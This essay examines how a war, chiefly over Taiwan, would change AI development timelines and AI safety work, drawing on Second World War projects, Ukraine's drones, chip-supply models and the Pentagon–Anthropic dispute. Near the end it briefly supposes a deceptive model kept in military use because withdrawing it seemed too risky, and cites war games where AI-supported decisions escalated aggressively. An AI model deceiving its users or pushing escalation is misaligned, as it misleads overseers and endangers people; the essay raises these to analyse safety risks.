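Taiwan's role in making chips was never as strong a deterrent to invasion as the chip industry hoped. In 2021, American chip executives doubted that China's leader would damage his own economy by taking Taiwan. A few months later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, told the executives that governments do seize territory even when doing so does them great harm.

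But that example also suggests that such decisions don't depend on chips. China has wanted Taiwan since long before it made chips, and the Communist Party has tied its legitimacy to unification. Bloomberg Economics thinks the most likely reason for an invasion is a belief in Beijing that Taiwan is about to become permanently separate. *Deterrence Failure in a Cross-Strait Conflict* (Boyd, Gady and Nouwens, 2023) describes a 2027 crisis unrelated to AI, in which a Chinese aircraft carrier explodes near Taiwan for unknown reasons and an angry public pushes the party into a blockade. The scenario is fictional, so it shows only that specialists on China's armed forces thought such a cause worth planning for.

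Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to matter most. They point out that China seems more interested in using AI in fields such as robotics than in reaching AGI first, and that outsiders don't know whether its leaders think AGI is close. On present evidence, AI is more likely to affect when China acts against Taiwan than whether it does. That could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to believe they were about to lose the AI race permanently.

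China's motive would also affect how long the supply of chips was cut off. A government that wanted to rule Taiwan would have good reason to spare the island's most valuable industry, though it might not be able to.

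## When war speeds up, redirects or stops a technology

A war would probably bring advanced AI sooner only if the chip factories survived and governments could pay for something that companies were not already buying. Allied radar met similar conditions, because bombers couldn't reach American factories and hardly anyone besides governments was paying for radar. A war that closed Taiwan's chip factories would almost certainly delay AI. Forecasting AI doesn't require settling whether war helps technology as a whole, which economists and historians still dispute.

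### The cases side by side

The table compares seven projects from the Second World War with drones in Ukraine and with AI today.

| Case | Maturity when war began | Use within the war | Scarce or distant supplies | Exposure to attack | Secrecy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied radar | Working sets | High | A strong microwave source, until 1940 | Britain bombed, US out of reach | Allies shared secrets | Much faster |
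| Japanese radar | Experimental sets | High, but recognised late | Researchers | Bombing hit about 80% of microwave production | Army and navy worked apart | Fell behind |
| V-2 rocket | In development by the army | Low | Steel | Bombed, then moved underground | Outsiders shut out | Faster, but as a weapon |
| Colossus | Tubes familiar from telephones | High | Few | Low | About 30 years | Faster, but few could build on it |
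| ENIAC | Untested idea | None, finished too late | Few | Out of reach | Public from 1946 | Faster, and many built on it |
| Zuse's computers | First machine built | Small | Money and staff | Z3 destroyed | Few people saw them | Slower |
| German reactor | Fission just discovered | None | Heavy water from Norway | Plant sabotaged and bombed | Secret | Never worked |
| Drones in Ukraine | Civilian models on sale | High | Foreign money | Within range of Russian missiles | Some data shared with allies | Much faster, for combat |
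| AI, late 2026 | Large commercial industry | Already in use | Chips from Taiwan | Fabs and data centers | Companies guard their methods | – |

A project could get wartime funding without helping in the war, as long as its funders expected it to be useful. The US Army believed in ENIAC, and Hitler eventually believed in the V-2. Physical losses, such as those of the Z3 computer and the Norwegian heavy-water plant, were harder to overcome because confidence in a project could not replace lost equipment.

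A technology's maturity mattered less than one might expect, at least for a country with money and factories safe from attack. German chemists split the atom in 1938. The US Army took over the American bomb project in 1942, built three new cities for it, and had a bomb in 1945. The project cost about 50 times what British planners had expected to pay for their own.

### Industries that began with military orders

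Ruttan's *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006) traces six American industries to military demand: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space. He thinks each would have developed much later without that demand. He came to this view reluctantly. He had discussed many of the same technologies in an earlier book but gave the military little attention, though its role was "sitting there in plain sight".

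Semiconductors are his best example. Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947 while looking for better parts for telephone networks. By 1953 the Army Signal Corps was paying for about half of Bell's transistor development, and it helped several companies build factories. In 1960 defence still accounted for almost 80 percent of semiconductor sales. Producing in such volume taught manufacturers to make the parts more cheaply, and the military's practice of buying from a second supplier brought new companies into the business.

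Military buyers also changed what some industries made. In 1950 the navy chose a reactor cooled by ordinary water for its first nuclear submarine, and that choice led directly to an early civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. In 1962 seven prototype plants were testing different designs, but within a few years the industry had settled on water-cooled reactors and stopped experimenting. Ruttan reports that cost and engineering problems later made those reactors uncompetitive in the United States. The navy's money sped up the arrival of nuclear power, but electricity companies might have chosen a different design.

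Most of Ruttan's evidence comes from the Cold War, when the superpowers armed themselves but didn't fight each other directly. Stian Westlake's essay *War*, published by Nesta, suggests that the Cold War may have produced so much new technology because it involved relatively little intense fighting. Radar fits that explanation, since Britain started to fund it in the 1930s out of fear of attack.

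The best evidence on how the Second World War affected later invention comes from Gross and Sampat (2023). *America, Jump-Started* uses data on every invention funded by the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that paid for the Radiation Laboratory. The agency's contracts helped create clusters of technology companies across the United States, with more start-ups and more jobs. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s, apparently because inventors and companies in a cluster attracted others.

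This is good evidence that a few years of spending can change where invention happens for decades. It is weaker evidence that the country invented more in total, since some of the people who moved into the favoured places and fields would have invented something elsewhere. In an earlier paper, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat (2020) also warned against applying the lessons of that war too widely.

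### What war takes away

Nef (1944) compared war and economic growth across two centuries of European history in *Wars and the Rise of Industrial Civilization, 1640-1740*. England's economy grew very rapidly between about 1570 and 1620, when the country was mostly at peace. Growth slowed markedly after 1640, and England fought far more often over the next hundred years. On the Continent, bloodshed declined over the same period, and France's economy grew faster than before.

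Nef also found that scientists of Newton's time had little enthusiasm or talent for making weapons. In the early eighteenth century, the council of the Royal Society designed an 80-gun warship so unstable that it needed extra planking around its hull.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr agreed with Nef. In a 1990 passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013), he wrote that the most warlike countries of the century before the Industrial Revolution gained little technology from their wars, and that the overall balance was negative. But there were gains. Ruttan points out that James Watt needed a cannon maker, John Wilkinson, to bore parts for his steam engines, because nobody else in England had a machine that could do it accurately.

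Nef's comparison can't prove that war caused the slowdown, because too much else changed between the two centuries. He warned that people easily exaggerate how much the Thirty Years' War contributed to Germany's decline.

Henry Tizard, who helped run wartime science and led the delegation that took the magnetron to America, said in 1948 that war benefits certain fields but "on the whole the advance of knowledge is slowed". The historian David Edgerton, who quotes him in Imperial College London's *Technologies of War and Peace*, thinks Tizard was probably right about civilian technology but adds that "we cannot really be certain".

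Edgerton also questions the usual story that war pushed civilian inventions forward. Even in peacetime, about three-quarters of the aircraft industry's output by value was military, and the navy was the main early customer for radio. If he is right, permanent military institutions contributed more to aviation and radio than war did.

### Less efficient factories

Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, challenges the belief that the war made American factories more productive. He measures total factor productivity, which is the output a factory gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. Its growth is roughly

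output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

The weights reflect the relative importance of labour and capital in production. Between 1941 and 1948 manufacturing capital grew by 6.75 percent a year, partly because the government had built so many plants. That alone should have added about 2 percent a year to output. But output grew more slowly than the weighted combination of capital and labour, so productivity fell by 1.4 percent a year, after rising by 3.05 percent a year from 1929 to 1941.

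US manufacturing productivity fell faster during the war itself, by 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945, according to Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*. Wartime figures are less reliable, because factories made new products and governments controlled prices. For example, a B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as a B-24. If it was worth three B-24s, the price of bombers had not really risen, but there was no market to show whether it was. Field therefore relies mainly on figures from 1941 and 1948, when factories were mostly making peacetime goods.

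Factories got better at making each weapon, but they kept having to switch to new ones and stopped making most of them when the war ended, so much of what they had learned was no longer useful. In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War*, Field also blames enemy action, which cut off natural rubber and reduced the supply of oil on the East Coast. Losing Taiwan's chips would be a similar shock, but much harder to work around.

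If productivity had kept rising at its earlier pace, factories in 1948 would have produced over a third more than they did from the same labour and equipment. That is a demanding comparison, since few industries improve so quickly for nearly two decades. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced by Field's argument. But even if Field has exaggerated the decline, he is still right that skill in building bombers is of limited use to a company that makes refrigerators.

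### Why they disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because these researchers measured different things. Ruttan studied six industries that succeeded. Gross and Sampat studied invention, Field studied the efficiency of factories, and Nef studied the growth of whole economies. A country can develop radar and computers while its factories become less efficient, as probably happened in the United States in the 1940s.

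The periods differ too. The scientists Nef described hardly knew how to help an army, but by 1940 physicists could build a microwave radar in months. During the Cold War, American researchers received decades of military funding without the kind of bombing that destroyed Zuse's computer.

The hardest question is what would have happened without war. Ruttan asks whether computers or jet airliners would have arrived as soon without military money, and they very likely would not have. Quiggin (2015), in *War and technological progress*, asks what else the same people and money could have done. He points out that penicillin, nuclear energy, computers and jet aircraft all rested on research from the 1920s and 1930s. Wartime governments applied this peacetime research, and the scientists they employed had less time to add to it.

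War's contribution to technology is easy to overestimate. People can see the jet engine in a museum, but IEEE-USA InSight notes that developments which never happened leave no trace. It cites public-key encryption, which now protects online shopping, as a rare case that allows a direct comparison, because military and civilian researchers invented it independently at about the same time. Westlake adds that the Cold War looks like a good investment partly because nobody started a nuclear war. A fair assessment would include the risk that half the world's cities would be destroyed.

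The sceptics are probably right about war's effect on technology as a whole, but Ruttan is probably right about the technologies that governments picked. His point matters more for AI timelines because a government at war would almost certainly pick AI. The average effect on all other fields is therefore little help in predicting when advanced AI would arrive.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has turned the small civilian drone into one of the war's main weapons. In July, President Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed to make 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Many people doubted him when he first promised a million a year.

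Other figures are broadly consistent with his. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated that Ukraine would make 8 to 9 million small attack drones that pilots fly through a video link this year, not counting bombers, fixed-wing models or interceptors. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, which reports his estimate, adds that Russia reportedly plans to make 7.3 million. Firsov says that because of the drones, Russian infantry now attack in twos, threes and fours instead of groups of 30 to 50.

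Official orders are also growing quickly. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that by October the defense ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. These figures cover one agency's purchases, not national production as the headline suggests. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day and wants to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

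These totals don't separate drones that can find a target on their own from those that need a pilot the whole way, so they measure the growth of drones better than the growth of autonomy. There is interest in autonomy, and Britain has signed a deal to use Ukrainian battlefield data to develop swarms of AI drones. Such data hardly exists outside a war, and it may give Ukraine and its partners a lasting advantage in military AI.

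The war in Ukraine redirected some AI work towards drones, but it has had no obvious effect on the leading general-purpose models or on the date of anything in a takeoff scenario. A cheap drone needs a small program that can recognise a vehicle and run on a chip the drone can carry, while the leading models need enormous data centers. American companies were building those for commercial reasons, and would almost certainly have built them if Russia had never invaded. The war might have had more effect if the United States, where the leading AI companies are based, had been fighting for its survival.

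### Why AI is not like radar in 1940

War can't multiply AI spending as much as it multiplied radar spending. By 1945 the Radiation Laboratory alone was spending 480 times as much in a year as Congress had granted for radar research in 1935. The same increase would raise Amazon's planned capital spending for this year to about $106 trillion, nearly the world's entire annual economic output.

Even in wartime, Ukraine's drone makers have grown no faster than the AI industry has without a war. Ten million drones a year is ten times what Zelensky promised at the end of 2023 for 2024. At its recent growth rate, the world's AI compute grows about elevenfold in two years.

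Ruttan did not expect private companies to pay for a technology like this. He argued that they rarely wait ten or twenty years for a return, and that most such technologies needed decades of support before anyone could make money from them. AI's early history fits his account, as the Pentagon's research agency had supported it since the early 1960s. But military money helps a technology most before companies can profit from it, and AI is well past that stage.

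Governments could still help with things that money alone doesn't buy quickly. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists the inputs that a state can build up and a rival can damage: chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. Each takes a different length of time to expand, so a country with plenty of chips may have to wait for the electricity to run them. The paper's model has no numbers yet, but it can help identify where wartime powers would matter most. For example, a government might help an AI company more by overriding local objections to a power station than by offering the company another $10 billion.

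AI is also immediately useful to an army, so it would not have to compete for attention as Wiener's computer did. But military demand might not speed up AI progress, because an army that needs help with targeting, translation and cyberattacks this month will want chips to run existing models, not to train new ones. Engineers would also learn a great deal about targeting systems, but some of that knowledge, like the skills learned in the bomber factories, might be of little use for anything else.

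### Would military spending outweigh lost chips?

The case for saying yes is that a frightened government would spend without limit, take chips from less urgent users, and sweep away obstacles. Gan's model, in which an 18-month takeoff stretches to about 31.7 months if no new chips arrive, gives a rough way to test it. Suppose the government multiplies the project's research compute by m on the first day. The takeoff then lasts

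31.7 / √m

months. To finish in 18 months despite the lost chips, m has to be about 3.1.

While the fabs are closed, a project can't triple its compute by spending more money, but a government order might triple it. A company that uses a third of its chips for research could stop serving customers and use all of them for research. The government could also take chips from other companies, which probably still have most of the world's supply. It could therefore make up for the lost chips during a short takeoff, if it believed that a better model was worth more than the services the reassigned chips were providing. If the army instead took half of the research chips for its own use, the takeoff would last about 45 months, the same as if missiles had destroyed them.

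Extra chips would also shorten the takeoff by less than a chip shortage would lengthen it. If the fabs survived and the government somehow doubled the project's compute on the first day, with normal growth afterwards, the takeoff would still last more than 14 months. That is a reduction of less than four months, whereas losing all new chips would add nearly 14. TSMC's most advanced lines are already full, so a government that offered more money would mostly outbid other customers.

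Traders on Manifold were also doubtful, and one of them argued that a war over Taiwan would be too short for military research to make up for the damage to the chip supply. That is probably true of the war itself, but less certain of the years after it. Computing improved fastest in the 1950s, after the Second World War, when the Cold War sustained military funding. A war over Taiwan in 2028 could lead governments to spend a decade funding fabs on several continents. Someone who expects advanced AI in the 2040s could therefore reasonably think that the war would bring it forward, but not someone who expects it by 2030, because the new fabs would open too late.

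### Which wars would do what

Conflict is most likely to shorten timelines when a leading AI country feels threatened but can still get chips. The clearest case is an arms race without fighting. A long American war far from Taiwan might have a similar effect if it led the government to speed up construction of power stations and data centers. Timelines would probably shorten by months rather than years, because companies are already building about as fast as the chip supply allows.

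A blockade or invasion of Taiwan would probably lengthen AI timelines, and so would a war between the United States and China that damaged data centers in both countries. A nuclear war could halt AI development for much longer than any of these calculations suggest, since it would destroy AI companies and their customers as well as the chips.

Limited attacks are more likely to change who leads than to change much when advanced AI arrives. If a rival was only six months behind, sabotage that slowed one country's main project by six months would barely affect the date at which advanced AI was first built. The winner might be a country outside the war. Nef describes how the long wars between France and Spain in the seventeenth century helped the Dutch capture much of Spain's foreign trade. A neutral country with data centers and spare electricity could attract engineers and investors in the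 same way, although it would still need chips.

On balance, a major war would probably delay AI. The war that people most often expect to involve both leading AI countries is one over Taiwan, which would also do the most damage to AI development. Fear of war tends to speed development up, but governments and companies are already spending partly because they fear falling behind. A forecast that extends the current growth of compute therefore already includes some of that effect, and should not add all of it again.

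## What a war would do to AI safety

A war that delayed advanced AI would give researchers more time to make it safe, but it would probably make their work harder. Governments at war rush new weapons into use, keep research secret and cut off contact with enemy scientists. How much the extra time helped would depend on how much safety work continued during the war and how long wartime controls lasted afterwards.

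Researchers use "securitization" to mean treating AI as a national security matter, with secrecy, state control and military priorities. It can happen without a war and has already started in the United States.

### Testing in a hurry

The Manhattan Project had to make safety decisions under wartime pressure. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might get hot enough to ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn up the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was practically impossible, and others rechecked the problem before the first test in July 1945. But everyone who checked worked for the project, and its physicists didn't write their main report on the question until August 1946, so no outsider could have caught an error before the test.

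The project took less care with risks to other people. The army had plans to evacuate families near the test site in New Mexico, but it didn't warn them about the test. Afterwards it announced that an ammunition store had exploded. The plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, released radioactive iodine, and people living downwind didn't learn how much until 1986. An AI project under similar pressure might guard against a failure that would ruin the project while neglecting harm to other people.

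Some of the carelessness continued after the war. Two Los Alamos physicists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died after accidents while working by hand with the same plutonium core. Daghlian's accident happened six days after Japan announced its surrender, and Slotin's nine months later. The laboratory switched to remote controls only after Slotin's accident.

The Pentagon adopted a wartime attitude to AI before the war with Iran. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) dates the Pentagon's three AI memoranda to January 9, seven weeks before the bombing began. On January 12, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said in a speech that "speed wins" and promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He gave the department's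 AI office 30 days to define measures of how fast it deployed AI, and told it to report on them at least monthly.

An office judged on speed gains as much by skipping a useful test as by cutting pointless paperwork. But some of the barriers Hegseth complained about concerned access to data, which may have little to do with safety. The speech is evidence of pressure to hurry, though it doesn't show that anyone has skipped a test.

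### Secrecy and outside review

Secrecy could have caused a nuclear accident at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. The army didn't tell the workers what the uranium was for, so they didn't know that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction, or that water made this more likely. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, noticed the danger. Los Alamos then sent Richard Feynman to help. He later recalled that the engineers redesigned their methods once the army let him explain the physics.

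The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, has recently brought some AI research under similar secrecy. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

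The NSA then asked companies to pause AI-powered cryptography research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all complied, according to anonymous sources in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, is less sure that every company did. The agency is also considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see important findings first, but it isn't clear whether these would become formal rules.

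There is a good case for this secrecy. Publishing a weakness before people can fix it helps thieves, and intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. Even without a war, the political attention has also led Anthropic and OpenAI to plan to move their systems to safer encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

The pause could have a drawback if it covers the companies' tests of their models' code-breaking ability. The companies were running those tests to learn what the models could do before releasing them, so stopping could leave everyone knowing less about the danger. VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. This may be stricter than any public safety review, but outsiders can't tell whether officials had good reasons for rejecting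 those models, or which dangers they missed in the ones they allowed.

Wartime secrecy doesn't reliably keep information from rivals. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to start a bomb project. If AI laboratories suddenly stopped publishing, a foreign government could similarly infer that they were working on a secret project.

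### Cooperation after the war

Wartime cooperation on nuclear research broke down after the war, even between close allies. Britain and the United States agreed in Quebec in 1943 to work on the bomb together, and a year later their leaders promised to continue once the war ended. In 1946 Congress passed a law that forbade sharing nuclear secrets with any other country. Most members of Congress didn't know about the Quebec agreement, because it was secret. Britain built its own bomb, and full cooperation didn't resume until 1958.

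British and American codebreakers did better. In March 1946 they signed a new agreement that is still the basis of their countries' intelligence alliance. They had a new common target in the Soviet Union, and no new law prevented them from working together.

Rivals took much longer to cooperate. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused. Scientists from both sides began meeting regularly in 1957 at the Pugwash conferences, which helped prepare the way for the first treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963. If a war over Taiwan cut off contact between American and Chinese AI researchers for that long, the whole takeoff could happen before contact resumed.

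### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon but refused to let it use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth wanted AI contracts to allow any lawful use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 to accept by February 27, and Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered it removed within 180 days.

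The government normally uses this power against foreign adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). A $200 million contract was at risk, and Anthropic says the label has cost it billions in business.

Courts have split over Hegseth's two designations of Anthropic, which he made under separate laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety, and also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation in September by two votes to one. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that restricted models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

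For now, the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government.

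The dispute began in January, so the war with Iran didn't cause it. Both sides were arguing over what the military could do with a finished model, not over testing. The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not private suppliers, should decide how an army fights. But the penalty went far beyond buying from someone else, and it shows other companies that they might be punished for setting safety limits.

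In a larger war a government would push harder, and fewer people might be in a position to object. Harry Truman had been vice-president for nearly three months and president for almost two weeks before he got his first full briefing on the atomic bomb. But courts don't always defer to the government in wartime. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court struck down Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills.

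### AI in weapons and command

The Pentagon's strategy includes AI agents that support decisions "from campaign planning through kill chain execution", according to Defense Mirror's *U.S. War Department Launches Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy*. A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Annett and Giordano argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, a National Defense University paper, that the Pentagon's plans change who has authority to make decisions.

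War gives armies practical reasons to hand over more of those decisions to AI. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so some drones trail a long fibre-optic cable. A commenter on *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* expects AI to make the cable unnecessary, because the drone could recognise targets itself after one short order.

Nuclear weapons are a greater worry. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think the idea might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground. Several governments have promised to keep people in control, but they might abandon that peacetime promise if they feared a surprise attack. AI might make more rational decisions than frightened leaders, but the little evidence available is discouraging. Peter Quaranto, writing for the University of Notre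 Dame's Kroc Institute, cites a study of war games in which AI-supported decisions tended towards aggressive escalation.

An army's dependence on a model would create another safety problem. If researchers discovered in peacetime that a model was deceiving its users, its maker could withdraw it. Once an army was using the model to choose targets and move supplies, it might lose a battle if the model were withdrawn. The appeals court worried about a model stopping when commanders need it, but it could be worse if a deceptive model stayed in use because nobody dared to stop it.

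### Would a delay give time for safety work?

Let T be the number of months until advanced AI arrives in peacetime, and D the delay that a war causes. Let s be the amount of useful safety work done each month after the war begins, as a share of the peacetime amount. The war leads to more safety work in total only if s(T + D) is greater than T, or

s > T/(T + D)

| Case | T | D | Safety work must stay above |
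|---|---|---|---|
| 18-month takeoff, no new chips | 18 months | 14 months | 57% of normal |
| 18-month takeoff, no new chips and half the old ones lost | 18 months | 27 months | 40% of normal |
| Advanced AI ten years away | 120 months | 18 months | 87% of normal |

The delays in the top two rows come from Gan's model of a takeoff. If a takeoff has just begun, the pace of safety work could fall by about two-fifths and the delay would still give researchers time to do as much in total. If advanced AI is ten years away, a lasting 13 percent fall in pace would cancel the benefit of an 18-month delay.

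The word "lasting" matters in that last case. If safety work fell by half for two years and then recovered, researchers would lose the equivalent of 12 months' work but gain 18 months. The American government lifted most secrecy orders on patents after the Second World War, but it made nuclear secrecy permanent. Secrecy around AI would probably become permanent too if leaders came out of the war believing that AI decides who wins.

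But some months of safety work are more useful than others. Researchers can study some dangers only in models capable of them, so they may learn little from extra time with weaker models. They also need chips, which the army and capability researchers would want too. A discovery helps only if the leading project hears about it and has time to apply it.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that a war leaving little room for safety research could also delay AGI significantly, if the United States and China sabotaged each other heavily enough. A delay is most likely to help safety if a blockade cuts off chips while AI companies still run themselves, can publish, and keep their safety staff. In a long war between the two countries, with secret state projects on both sides, safety work could easily fall by more than half.

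### A lead too small to spend on caution

A country that is well ahead in AI has time to stop and fix a dangerous model, and some people fear that a war over Taiwan would take away that time. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* tries to quantify this using the AI 2027 scenario. In the scenario's race ending, extremely capable AI exists by November 2027. In the slowdown ending, by the post's reading, a convincing case that such an AI is safe appears between December 2027 and June 2028, so caution adds one to seven months.

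In the post's simulation, the United States has a three-month lead after an early invasion and a theft, which would probably not be enough. After a later invasion, it has an eight-month lead, just long enough for the longest pause, but the author still fears that China would overtake the United States during the pause and release a dangerous AI of its own.

One objection is that, in the simulation, the United States keeps a useful lead despite the invasion if China doesn't steal an American model. The theft matters at least as much as the war, so a war could preserve the lead as well as threaten it if it made AI companies protect their models better.

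The simulation also lets China's computing power keep growing at its old rate. If the war cut off new chips for both countries, both would slow down, and the same gap in ability would take longer to close. In Gan's model, the research that a company does in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff would take nearly eight months if its computing power had not grown since the start. A three-month lead could become a lead of nearly eight months, which would be long enough for the pause.

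The leading country also seems unlikely to use its lead for caution. By the end of 1944, American investigators had learned from captured documents that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for that reason, but almost everyone else stayed, and the United States went on to build and use the bombs. In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee also votes to continue while America is ahead.

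The argument is strongest for a war that hurts American chip supplies much more than Chinese ones and comes after a major theft. In other wars, leaders' willingness to pause may matter more than the exact length of their lead.

### What scenario writers and planners can do

A writer who leaves war out of a scenario can tell readers so in two sentences: "This story assumes that Taiwan's chip exports continue until 2030. We think there is a 30 percent chance that they won't, which would delay these events by about a year." The numbers could be wrong, but stating them lets readers dispute them.

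A team with more time could write a variant in which a war starts for reasons unrelated to AI, perhaps with a collision at sea and a 20-week blockade. The technical assumptions should stay the same as in the main story, so that any difference comes from the war. The blockade would be worth trying at two dates, before and after AI takes over most AI research, because a chip shortage and a change of management would have different effects in each case. The variant should follow the safety staff as closely as the chips, including who can still test a new model and who can refuse to deploy it.

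Anyone proposing an agreement on AI should consider which parts of it would survive a war. Inspections under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine, even though the two countries were not fighting each other directly. It said it would still respect the limits on warheads. An AI agreement therefore needs ways to check compliance, such as satellite images and records of electricity use, that don't depend on visits to data centers.

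Simple promises may last longer. India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear sites and have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992, even after they fought in 1999. The United States and China could make a similar promise about AI systems that control nuclear weapons, or keep a direct line open between their AI safety institutes. Quaranto recommends starting with voluntary steps like these if governments won't yet sign a treaty.

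Governments could also give some independent evaluators security clearances now, while there is time to debate who should get them. If a war made the leading models secret, those evaluators could keep testing them. Segrè could spot the danger at Oak Ridge because he already worked on the project and knew what the uranium was for.
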